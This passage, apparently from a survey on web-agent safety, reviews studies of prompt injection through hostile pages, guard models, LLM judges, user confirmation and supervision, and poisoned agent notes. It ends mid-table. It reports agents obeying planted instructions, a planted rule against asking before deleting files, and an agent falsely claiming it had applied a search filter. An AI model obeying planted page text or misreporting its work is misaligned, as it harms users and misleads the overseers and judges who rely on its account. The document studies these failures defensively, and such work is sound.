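None of these studies attacked a web agent, trained it on ordinary demonstrations and attacked it again, which would directly test whether the demonstrations protect it. The claim that they don't is therefore an inference, based on the training objective and on causal confusion in simpler systems. Attacks on prompted agents show only that hostile pages are a real danger.

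Hahm and colleagues compared models before and after training on recorded web navigation, but they tested harmful requests from the user, not hostile pages. The closest test of hostile pages comes from Hashmi and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on form-filling tasks in simulated web pages. The first three rounds of training contained no planted instructions. Over those rounds, the share of tasks the model completed rose from 74.9% to 79.3% without an attack and from 48.1% to 54.3% under attack.

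Practice on honest tasks improved results on hostile pages, which counts somewhat against the argument. But the model learned by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, not by imitating people. The score also counts completed tasks, so an agent that gets better at filling in forms will score higher even if it is no better at spotting tricks. After training, the model kept 68% of its normal performance under attack, up only slightly from 64%.

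Hashmi and colleagues also tried skipping this practice and going straight to training with attacks. The final model's task completion rate was 4.67 percentage points lower without an attack but only 0.44 points lower with one. They conclude that the comparison does not show that the practice improves robustness.

A proper test would have to report partial and full success separately, because demonstrations could change them in different ways. Suppose planted text diverts an agent in 40 of 100 attacks, and the agent is so clumsy that it completes the attacker's goal in only four of them. After training on demonstrations it still gets diverted 40 times but is competent enough to complete the goal in 20. Full success has risen from 4% to 20%, although the agent is no more gullible than before. (These numbers are invented, but Hahm and colleagues' models completed more harmful tasks for much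 the same reason.)

### Resistance from other training

Ordinary demonstrations may not need to teach resistance to hostile pages, because capable models may already have learned it from other training. Under Bayes' rule, if the demonstrations are equally consistent with following the user's instructions and following the page's, the model's earlier inclination determines which it follows. A developer can shape that inclination before collecting any demonstrations.

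The pop-up study may show such an effect. When the pop-up showed a fake virus warning, GPT-4-Turbo clicked it on 90.0% of steps if it had only screenshots and 58.3% if it also received the page's text. GPT-4o clicked it on 1.1% of steps on VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text had taught the models to avoid such warnings. If so, the training carried over poorly to the same warning in an image.

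Later models also differ a lot in how well they resist planted instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that such instructions affected six frontier models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Even at the 13% rate, an agent that visited ten hostile pages would be affected at least once about 75% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Small changes to the interface or context could also double the attacks' success rate, so resistance on tested pages doesn't extend evenly to new ones.

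Training aimed at this problem doesn't always help either. OpenAI trained o1 to rank instructions by their source, and WASP delivered web pages through the lowest-ranked channel. The planted text still diverted o1 more often than it did any other model in the benchmark. That was an early version of the technique, and newer models may do much better.

It isn't clear how much of a model's existing resistance to hostile pages remains after it learns from demonstrations. Llama became less likely to refuse harmful requests in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, but this doesn't settle the question, because resisting hostile pages is a different skill.

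### Recording hostile pages on purpose

Developers can also show demonstrators hostile pages. In the two-rule example, suppose a notice says to press "Reset all" and the demonstrator presses "Submit". If the user rule gave that click a probability of 99% and the page rule gave it 1%, this step multiplies the odds for the user rule by 99. Two such steps multiply them by 9,801, a larger shift than any number of honest pages could produce.

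A real model could learn rules other than these two, such as ignoring notices that look like the recorded ones while still obeying others. The coverage problem would then return for every hostile page the developer didn't think of, and human attackers who adapt to the agent will look for those pages.

The demonstrators also have to make the right choice. People fall for dark patterns too, and an agent trained on recordings of people being deceived by a page learns to be deceived as well. This happened when Boisvert and colleagues trained a model on recordings from hijacked agents.

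The recordings also need to include genuine notices. If every notice in them is a trick, the agent may learn to ignore all notices and lose its work when a real one warns that its session is about to expire. A useful set of recordings would show similar pages on which the demonstrator follows the real warning and ignores the planted one, with a note explaining how they could tell. These recordings are more expensive to make than recordings of ordinary browsing, and most of the difficulty shifts to the people who have to invent the hostile pages.

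## Human labels of risky actions and failed runs

Human labels can show how harmful a wrong action would be, which demonstrations do not. Reviewers rate a single click, each step of a run, or the whole run. Developers use these ratings to train and test guard models, which can stop an action before it takes effect. They also use them to check how far they can trust an automated judge.

### Rating single actions

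Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 labelled actions from 193 live websites in 22 domains. Each action has one of three risk levels:

- **Safe** actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- **Low-risk** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- **High-risk** actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Posting the review publicly is one example.

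The annotators were trained professionals who had passed a qualification test. Each spent up to an hour on one website looking for actions that change something. They recorded each action and gave it a risk level after completing any steps it required, such as filling in a form before labelling its "Submit" button. They carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and they could change the label after seeing the result. Anything they left unmarked on a page counted as safe, so a risky button that an annotator overlooked would be labelled safe unless a reviewer noticed.

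Three reviewers checked the labels against the definitions and went back to the live page when they were unsure. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often two people independently chose the same risk level, so it's hard to know how clear the line between low and high risk is in practice.

A guard model receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions, and predicts the action's risk level. The most important measure is recall on high-risk actions, the share of them it identifies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, all now superseded, identified between 24% and 59% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether they received screenshots or text. The smaller GPT-4o-mini identified almost 80% on one test set, but with the same kind of input it identified at most 22% of low-risk actions, probably because it labelled many of them high-risk.

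Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads screenshots, on 1,982 of the labeled actions, and it performed much better afterward. The table gives its results before and after training.

| Test actions from | Accuracy over three levels | High-risk recall |
|---|---|---|
| Websites in the training data | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar domains | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
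| New, little-visited websites | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| New domains (social and entertainment) | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |

The guard did about as well on new websites as on familiar ones, so it had learned more than the layout of particular pages. It did worse on new kinds of website, missing a third of high-risk actions on social and entertainment sites. A smaller fine-tuned model that read text missed only about a quarter of them but was less accurate. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

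Some of the guards' mistakes come from judging a button by its name instead of by what it does. One model rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk when it only led to the next page of a booking. Another mistake was to rate a checkbox in a US passport application as low-risk instead of safe. The application is important, but ticking the box doesn't commit the user to anything until they submit the form.

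### Rating actions against the user's request

WebGuard doesn't give its guards the user's request and instructs them to rate each action on its own. A click on "Reset all" therefore gets the same rating whether the user wanted to clear the form or a planted notice prompted the click.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) labelled actions by whether they serve the user's request. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions: the agent takes it to serve the user, not to follow some other instruction; it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences; and it can reasonably contribute to the task. It doesn't have to be efficient or successful, so opening the wrong menu while looking for the right one still counts as aligned.

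Their benchmark, MisActBench, has 2,264 labelled actions from 558 runs of computer-use agents. Of these, 1,000 are misaligned, and the labels record why:

- 562 followed a malicious instruction;
- 210 did harm through the agent's own error;
- 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task.

With these categories, a reviewer can distinguish an agent that misread the customer-record form from one that obeyed the notice, which would not be possible with the label "not requested" alone.

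Three annotators labelled each action independently, and the majority decided. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.84. The way the team gathered the runs may have made agreement easier, though, because everyday runs probably contain more borderline cases. The team kept only the attacked runs in which the attack had succeeded. Harmful accidents are rare, so they also staged some. A language model chose a plausible accident, such as deleting a particular file, and an agent carried it out as a separate task. The team then spliced the resulting actions into an ordinary run. Before the labelling began, an annotator also removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space.

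Ning and colleagues also built a guard, DeAction, that checks each action before the agent performs it. A quick check lets obviously appropriate actions through. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the user's request. If DeAction rejects an action, it explains why and the agent proposes a different one.

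Using GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction recognised 76.8% of the misaligned actions (its recall), and 89.9% of its objections were right (its precision). InferAct, an older method, had a recall of 96.0% running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a precision of only 48.4%. That is barely better than objecting to every action, which would give a precision of 44% because that is the share of actions in the benchmark that are misaligned.

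### Why most stops can be mistaken

Precision depends heavily on how common bad actions are. They are probably far more common in WebGuard and MisActBench than in ordinary browsing, because the makers of both looked for such actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are high-risk. A guard recognises 90% of the high-risk actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

| | High-risk | Other | Total |
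|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| **Allowed** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 stops are right, or about 27%. In general,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of actions that are high-risk, *r* is the guard's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate. In WebGuard's data, *p* is about 22%, and the same guard would have a precision of about 84%. The guard hasn't changed, but there are now many more high-risk actions to find and fewer harmless ones to stop by mistake.

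If each task takes 20 steps, 1,000 actions make up 50 tasks, so a user would face roughly one mistaken stop per task. For nine in ten stops to be right, the guard would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% without losing any recall. Lowering the guard's threshold to catch the last two high-risk actions would cause more false alarms.

DeAction's published figures allow a similar estimate. Its precision of 89.9% and recall of 76.8% on MisActBench imply that it wrongly flags about 7% of aligned actions. If only 2% of an agent's actions were misaligned, and DeAction's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, about 19% of the actions it flagged would be misaligned. This estimate is rough because everyday mistakes may be harder to spot than successful attacks, and everyday correct actions may be easier to recognize as correct.

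A false alarm does less harm in DeAction than in a system that asks the user each time, because the agent can usually revise its action without involving anyone. Users who are interrupted by every false alarm may also start approving requests out of habit. Ning and colleagues report that DeAction cut successful attacks by more than 90% in live tests and that agents completed at least as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

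### Rating whole runs

Some harm is visible only over a whole run. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, but adding the same item five times and then checking out is a problem. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. The experts judged whether the agent in each run achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions.

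The team then compared 12 judges with the experts. No judge had a precision above 70% on success, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. A developer who used such a judge to select training data would train the agent on those failures too. The benchmarks' own scripts were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script rejected a correct answer about the national park nearest to Maine's largest city because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

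On side effects the judges did much worse. The table shows four of them, each of which answered all three questions.

| Judge and what it read of the final page | Success: precision / recall | Side effects: precision / recall | Repetition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text outline | 69.8% / 83.1% | 7.7% / 91.7% | 80.4% / 96.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% / 76.3% | 14.1% / 44.4% | 82.0% / 94.5% |
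| Llama 3.3, text outline | 67.7% / 79.0% | 6.9% / 79.2% | 80.1% / 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text outline | 64.3% / 89.8% | 9.0% / 55.6% | 88.1% / 72.6% |

Judging by the recall figures, the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. GPT-4o recognised 66 of these, but it flagged roughly 860 runs, more than three-quarters of the total. Its precision of 7.7% is hardly better than the 6.5% it would get by flagging every run. Claude was the most precise, but it missed more than half of the side effects and still raised about six false alarms for each one it found. If a developer penalised an agent whenever Claude reported a side effect, most of the penalties would be for runs that had none.

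The low base rate explains part of this, as it does for guards, but the wording of the question may explain more. Almost any unnecessary action could have some side effect, so a judge that takes the question literally will answer yes far more often than an expert who has real damage in mind.

It's also unclear how well the experts would agree about side effects. A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time, but Lù and colleagues give no such figure for side effects. Raw agreement would be a poor measure because side effects are rare. Without a better measure, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the judges' errors and how much from uncertain labels.

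Many of the judges' mistakes about whether a run had succeeded came from relying on the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

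### Newer judges

Those judges ran on models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are better at recognising success. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 931 runs by phone agents, 53% of which people had marked as successful. A simple judge running on Gemini 3 Flash, given up to 48 screenshots per run, was right 90.9% of the time. Two human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average before discussing their differences. The best judges seem about as reliable as a single annotator at recognising success, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

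The annotators in that study labelled only success. One of the judges used AgentRewardBench's questions, including the one about side effects, but the researchers scored only its answer about success. The improvement is therefore little evidence of whether newer judges notice harm. In the earlier AgentHorizon example, Claude Opus 4.7 passed a recording that included publishing unrequested content, which suggests that newer judges may still miss it.

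Some shortcuts that work for judging success may hide side effects. In the phone study, 16 sharper screenshots gave better results than 192 blurry ones at about the same cost. The final screens often show whether a task succeeded, so a judge can skip many earlier ones. But if an agent presses "Reset all" and then repairs the form, the evidence might be in a screenshot the judge never received.

### Labelling every step

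In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' runs on 305 Linux desktop tasks. They divided each task into an average of about nine subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The work produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

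At first, reviewers read the annotators' labels and commented on them. They were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to give complete feedback, because a task could take 5 to 20 hours to label. The team then had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's answers, and software highlighted the differences between the two independent sets of labels.

In the table, the scores for a person and the best judge are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

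| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Person's score | Best judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished. It was much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was possible and whether a step helped. These questions are also harder for people, since a menu option may look missing until someone opens the right submenu. But people still agreed well with each other on the answers, so ambiguity can't fully explain the judge's low scores.

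The judge's errors also leaned towards calling tasks feasible. People answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 9.7% of the time without reasoning and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Using such a judge to assign rewards could do some harm, because an agent that recognises an impossible task and stops would appear to have given up too early.

Judging the whole collection with this model cost about $250, compared with thousands of hours of skilled human work, so developers will be tempted to use model judges even where people are clearly better. That may be reasonable for overall scores, since the judge agreed with people about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%).

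Step labels also show behaviour that a final score doesn't. Claude Opus 5 completed all the subgoals in one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. But the labels don't record whether any of those steps did harm, and the company managing the annotation removed tasks with safety concerns before labelling began. OSWorld-Pro is therefore good evidence that people can label steps reliably, but not that they can do so for unsafe steps.

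### Completing a task without breaking a rule

Before an agent starts, people can also write down what it must not do. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business applications, including one for managing customer records. Some rules require the agent to ask before it deletes a record. Others forbid it to open certain pages, invent missing data or follow instructions hidden in a form field. If rules conflict, the organisation's policy outranks the user's preferences, which outrank the task.

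The main measure is completion under policy:

CuP = (1/*T*) Σₜ *C*ₜ · 1[*V*ₜ = 0].

*T* is the number of tasks, *C*ₜ is 1 if the agent completed task *t* and 0 otherwise, and *V*ₜ is the number of times it broke a rule. The bracket equals 1 only if the agent broke no rules, so one violation cancels the credit for the task. An agent that does nothing also scores 0, because it completes no tasks. In the customer-record task, an agent would get credit only if it saved the right values and never pressed "Reset all". Repairing the form afterwards would not restore the credit.

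| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. WebVoyager had the smallest gap between the two rates, and Levy and colleagues attribute this to its incompetence, since it rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. Agents most often broke the rules about asking for consent and sticking to the instructions and data they had been given.

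The scoring was generous, since a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. Each agent completed between 2% and 5% of tasks without a violation on all three attempts. But all three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2025) had reported the same two averages in a workshop version of the benchmark with only 222 tasks and 646 rules. It would be odd for the larger set to give identical results, so the figures may describe the smaller one.

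Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while ordinary completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents can't handle many constraints at once. Some of this fall would happen even if agents followed each rule equally well however many there were. An agent with an independent 5% chance of breaking each rule would follow a single rule 95% of the time but a full set of ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A business with dozens of rules would need an agent with a very low error rate on each.

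The score also depends on how software checks the rules. To test whether the agent asks for consent, the software compares its question with a required message and accepts it if the wording is similar enough, so an agent that asks clearly in quite different words could fail. The simulated user always approves, so the test shows whether the agent asks, but not whether asking would have prevented a mistake.

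### What the labels leave out

The same click can be harmless for one user and harmful for another. Clicking "Submit" on a practice copy of a customer database affects nobody, but on the live system it might email the customer. Cancelling a refundable booking is a nuisance, while cancelling a non-refundable one may cost hundreds of dollars, and the button can look the same. WebGuard's labels describe what an action would typically do, without considering the user's goal or account details. MisActBench's labels account for the goal, but not for preferences the user never stated, such as wanting to approve every message to a particular client.

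ST-WebAgentBench writes the organisation's and the user's wishes into its rules. This works when someone can foresee the problem, but a rule against deleting records wouldn't catch an agent that overwrites every field in a record.

Reviewers are also limited by what the recording contains. AgentRewardBench's experts could consult the page's text outline and open the test website if the screenshots weren't enough, and WebGuard's annotators could try an action to see its effect. A reviewer with only a saved run can't do either. If saving a customer's record starts a new subscription, the charge may not appear until next month, so anyone who labels the run today will see nothing wrong. Guards have even less information, since they have to predict the consequences before the action happens.

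Text planted on an untrusted page can influence the judges and guards that read it as well as the agent, another weakness that human reviewers mostly don't share. AgentRewardBench's judges also read the agent's reasoning, so a deceived agent can pass the deception on to them. DeAction avoids this by not using the agent's reasoning, but it still has to read the screen to look for planted instructions. The attacks in MisActBench came from benchmarks designed to fool agents, so its results don't show how well DeAction would handle a page written to fool the guard too.

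Giving a judge less to read may make it harder to mislead, with little loss of accuracy. In the phone study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one judge model and not at all for another. A judge that sees only screenshots can't be misled by the agent's reasoning or by text that the page doesn't display, though a visible notice could still mislead it.

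Many of ST-WebAgentBench's checks avoid the problem differently, by using ordinary code to compare the page's address with a list of forbidden ones or count how often the agent pressed a certain button. A notice on the page that presents "Reset all" as part of the task can't change the result, but the code only counts clicks on that button if someone thought to forbid them.

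## User approval and supervision during a task

The user knows what they wanted, which reviewers and guard models have to infer. An agent can draw on that knowledge by stopping before a consequential action, describing it and waiting for approval. The user can also watch the run and interrupt it, or take over the browser, do a few steps by hand and give control back. Some agents keep notes from one task for use in the next, and a person can check those notes before the agent relies on them.

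In the customer-record task, a user who is watching can stop the agent from pressing "Reset all" even if the agent doesn't ask first. Someone reviewing the agent's notes could delete a rule such as "clear the form before every update", which would otherwise cause the same mistake in later tasks.

User approval and supervision work only if the agent asks at the right moments and the person notices what is wrong. Agents now ask quite reliably, according to developers' own tests, but people are much less reliable at noticing problems.

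### When agents ask

OpenAI built confirmation prompts into Operator and kept them in ChatGPT agent, a later product that combines Operator's browser with a research tool. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent should ask before finalising any action that changes something in the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. On sensitive sites, such as bank or email sites, it also switches to a "watch mode" for the rest of the task and pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This makes it likely that someone is present, though they may not be paying attention.

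OpenAI originally trained its models to follow one fixed set of rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which OpenAI trains the model to follow a written confirmation policy that it receives with its other instructions. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build products on the model can add their own. OpenAI can now correct a bad rule without retraining the model. Users could in principle set stricter rules for themselves, but OpenAI did not offer this at launch.

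The table shows how often the models asked when they should have. The last column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| High-stakes communications | 99.9% | 100% | 98% |
| Overall (2025) or general (2026) | 91.0% | 94% | 94% |

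OpenAI used a new test in 2026, so the first column isn't comparable with the others. OpenAI also considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the failures were errors in the test.

If an agent asks for ordinary confirmations 94% of the time and its misses are independent, it will skip at least one in 27% of tasks that call for five (1 − 0.94⁵). The table also leaves out unnecessary questions, which waste the user's time. OpenAI treats these as a fault and tracks them in ChatGPT conversations alongside deceptive behaviour. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warns users that confirmations and watch mode don't eliminate all risks.

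Agents differ in when they stop to ask for the user's approval. In 2025 tests by Tang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use stopped to ask before accepting terms of service. Operator also stopped before creating an account or sharing the user's location. Four general-purpose models, run through a browser-control framework called Browser Use, never stopped to protect the user and gave up only when they could not finish the task.

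### People and agents on manipulative websites

Those tests were the first half of a study that compared agents, people, and people supervising an agent on the same tasks. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites in the style of well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with a single dark pattern. Six agents attempted all 16 tasks. Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, the best-performing of the six agents. The participants used fictional personal details and did not know the study was about dark patterns.

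The supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. They could not take over and correct the agent, so the experiment does not test takeovers.

The percentages in the table are the shares of participants who avoided each dark pattern.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
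| Unnecessary extra steps | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Bait and switch | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Details hidden until late, such as an extra item in the cart | Avoided | 70.0% | 100% |
| Layout that favours one option | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Too many choices | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading claims about what others do | Avoided | 100% | 90.9% |
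| Nagging | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| False urgency | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful default settings | Asked the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Asked the user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Asked the user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked the user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
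| Important information in disguise | Asked the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |

People fell for the 16 patterns an average of 28% of the time when working alone and 15% when supervising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running through Browser Use, each fell for six of the 16. Operator fell for none outright but left the decision to the user on five.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a result by roughly nine percentage points. The two worse results reflect differences of one person and about two people, so neither is good evidence that supervision did harm.

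Operator, rather than its supervisors, probably accounts for much of the improvement. It had avoided the first 11 patterns without help, and people supervising it avoided them 98% of the time. On the five where it had correctly asked the user in the earlier test, supervisors avoided the pattern only 54% of the time. People working alone avoided those five 33% of the time, so supervision seems to have helped, but the same five still accounted for over 90% of the supervised failures.

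People failed mostly out of habit. Five said they skimmed the page for anything that "jumps out", and several created an account because websites usually require one. They were better than many agents at noticing unwanted results. When a shop slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it. All four agents using Browser Use failed that task, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which noted the duplicate item but went to the checkout anyway.

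The supervisors' main advantage was caution. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they had not recognised the dark pattern, but it left the task unfinished.

Supervision made people less observant in other ways. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the site and realised they might be too small. The display also showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 of the 22 participants had to guess its reasons. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to choose between products themselves, preferably from a short list.

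The websites were simple copies and no real money was at stake, so people may have been less careful than they would be at home. Real sites also combine several dark patterns, which could make the patterns harder to resist. The agents date from 2025, so the results for people are likely to stay accurate longer than the results for agents.

### Confidence in wrong results

The supervisors in that study had to keep up with a video. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gave people more control and more evidence. Its three studies, of 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent built for supervision. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and look through screenshots of past steps.

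In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser had gained only two.

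The log was long and repetitive, which was part of the trouble. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether a finished task's result was correct. The figures below are for tasks with a wrong result.

| Summary of the run | Correct judgements of wrong results |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% |
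| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% |

Each format had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the format also mattered. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A list of assumptions can show that the agent estimated a ticket price, which an account of its successful steps may omit.

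The third study tested an interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong result (by 0.85 standard deviations). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a clearer display can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

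In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a larger study of programming. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had an error that the tests missed in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

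Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the tests had missed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in faulty code. More experienced programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants checked the work beyond running the compulsory tests. They examined a risk related to the task's requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence that could expose the error in 35, and recognised the error in 30.

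One task shows why so many checks failed to find errors. The code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, participants had to work out which requirement the existing tests left out. Many asked the agent to check its own code instead.

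An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in the second order, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If it holds for web agents, users would be least alert to a rare error after a long run of good results.

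The exact rates don't apply to web tasks. Most people can understand a button more easily than code, but they can't test a purchase beforehand the way a programmer can run code repeatedly before handing it in. A confirmation page could act like the passing tests, since it shows that the order went through but not that the agent chose the right product.

### Reviewing an agent's notes

In *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), people did much better at checking an agent's stored notes. The agent practised on Office tasks in a browser, and a language model turned the results into short written lessons. Experts corrected or deleted the bad lessons, and the agent then used the approved lessons without changing them.

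To test the safety of this arrangement, the researchers gave the agent 60 malicious instructions, each meant to leave a harmful rule in its notes. Automated filters stopped 47. Human reviewers found and removed all 13 that got through, including a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

This was easier than supervising a run. The reviewers read short sentences instead of a changing web page, and nothing happened while they were thinking. They were also looking for bad entries, while the participants in the other studies were trying to complete a task. Most importantly, a reviewer can see that a rule against asking permission to delete files is alarming without knowing what the user wanted or what the agent overlooked, whereas someone checking the aquarium result has to notice that a price is missing.

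The perfect score is also based on only 13 entries. Reviewers who miss one harmful entry in five would still catch 13 out of 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the instruction remained almost word for word, so a reworded harmful rule would have counted as a success for the filters. Subtler entries would probably also be harder to catch. For example, a note to use the first address in a customer's record sounds sensible but would be wrong for any customer who has moved.

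Experienced reviewers took an hour to check 50 entries in a spreadsheet, but only about seven minutes with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases. At that speed, 1,000 entries would take a little over two hours, but Nguyen and colleagues expect that a busy agent could produce thousands a day. Highlighting might also draw reviewers' attention away from everything else, as the agent's choices did for supervisors on the shopping sites.

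Reviewing the notes is a good use of human time because one correction can improve many later tasks. But the review improved ordinary performance only modestly. OpenAI's computer-use model completed 25% of 36 PowerPoint tasks without notes, 47% with unchecked notes and about 53% with reviewed notes, so the review added roughly two completed tasks.

### Corrections as training data

Every approval, refusal and takeover leaves a record that a developer could train on. Such records have two real advantages over demonstrations.

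A user's corrections come from situations that the agent got itself into. If the agent opens the wrong customer's page and the user takes over and goes back, this records the kind of recovery that DAgger, the method of asking the demonstrator again, was designed to collect. A correction also identifies both a wrong action and a right one, a comparison that behaviour cloning does not offer. If the agent proposes "Reset all" and the user refuses and presses "Submit", a developer can train the model to prefer "Submit" to "Reset all" on that page.

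A refusal without a takeover is less useful because it rules out one action but doesn't show what the agent should have done. Participants using Magentic-UI found it limiting to only accept or reject an action, and wanted to suggest an alternative.

Approvals are the least reliable part of the record. Suppose an agent requests approval for 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. The user reads one request in five, refuses every harmful action they read about, and approves everything else.

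| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
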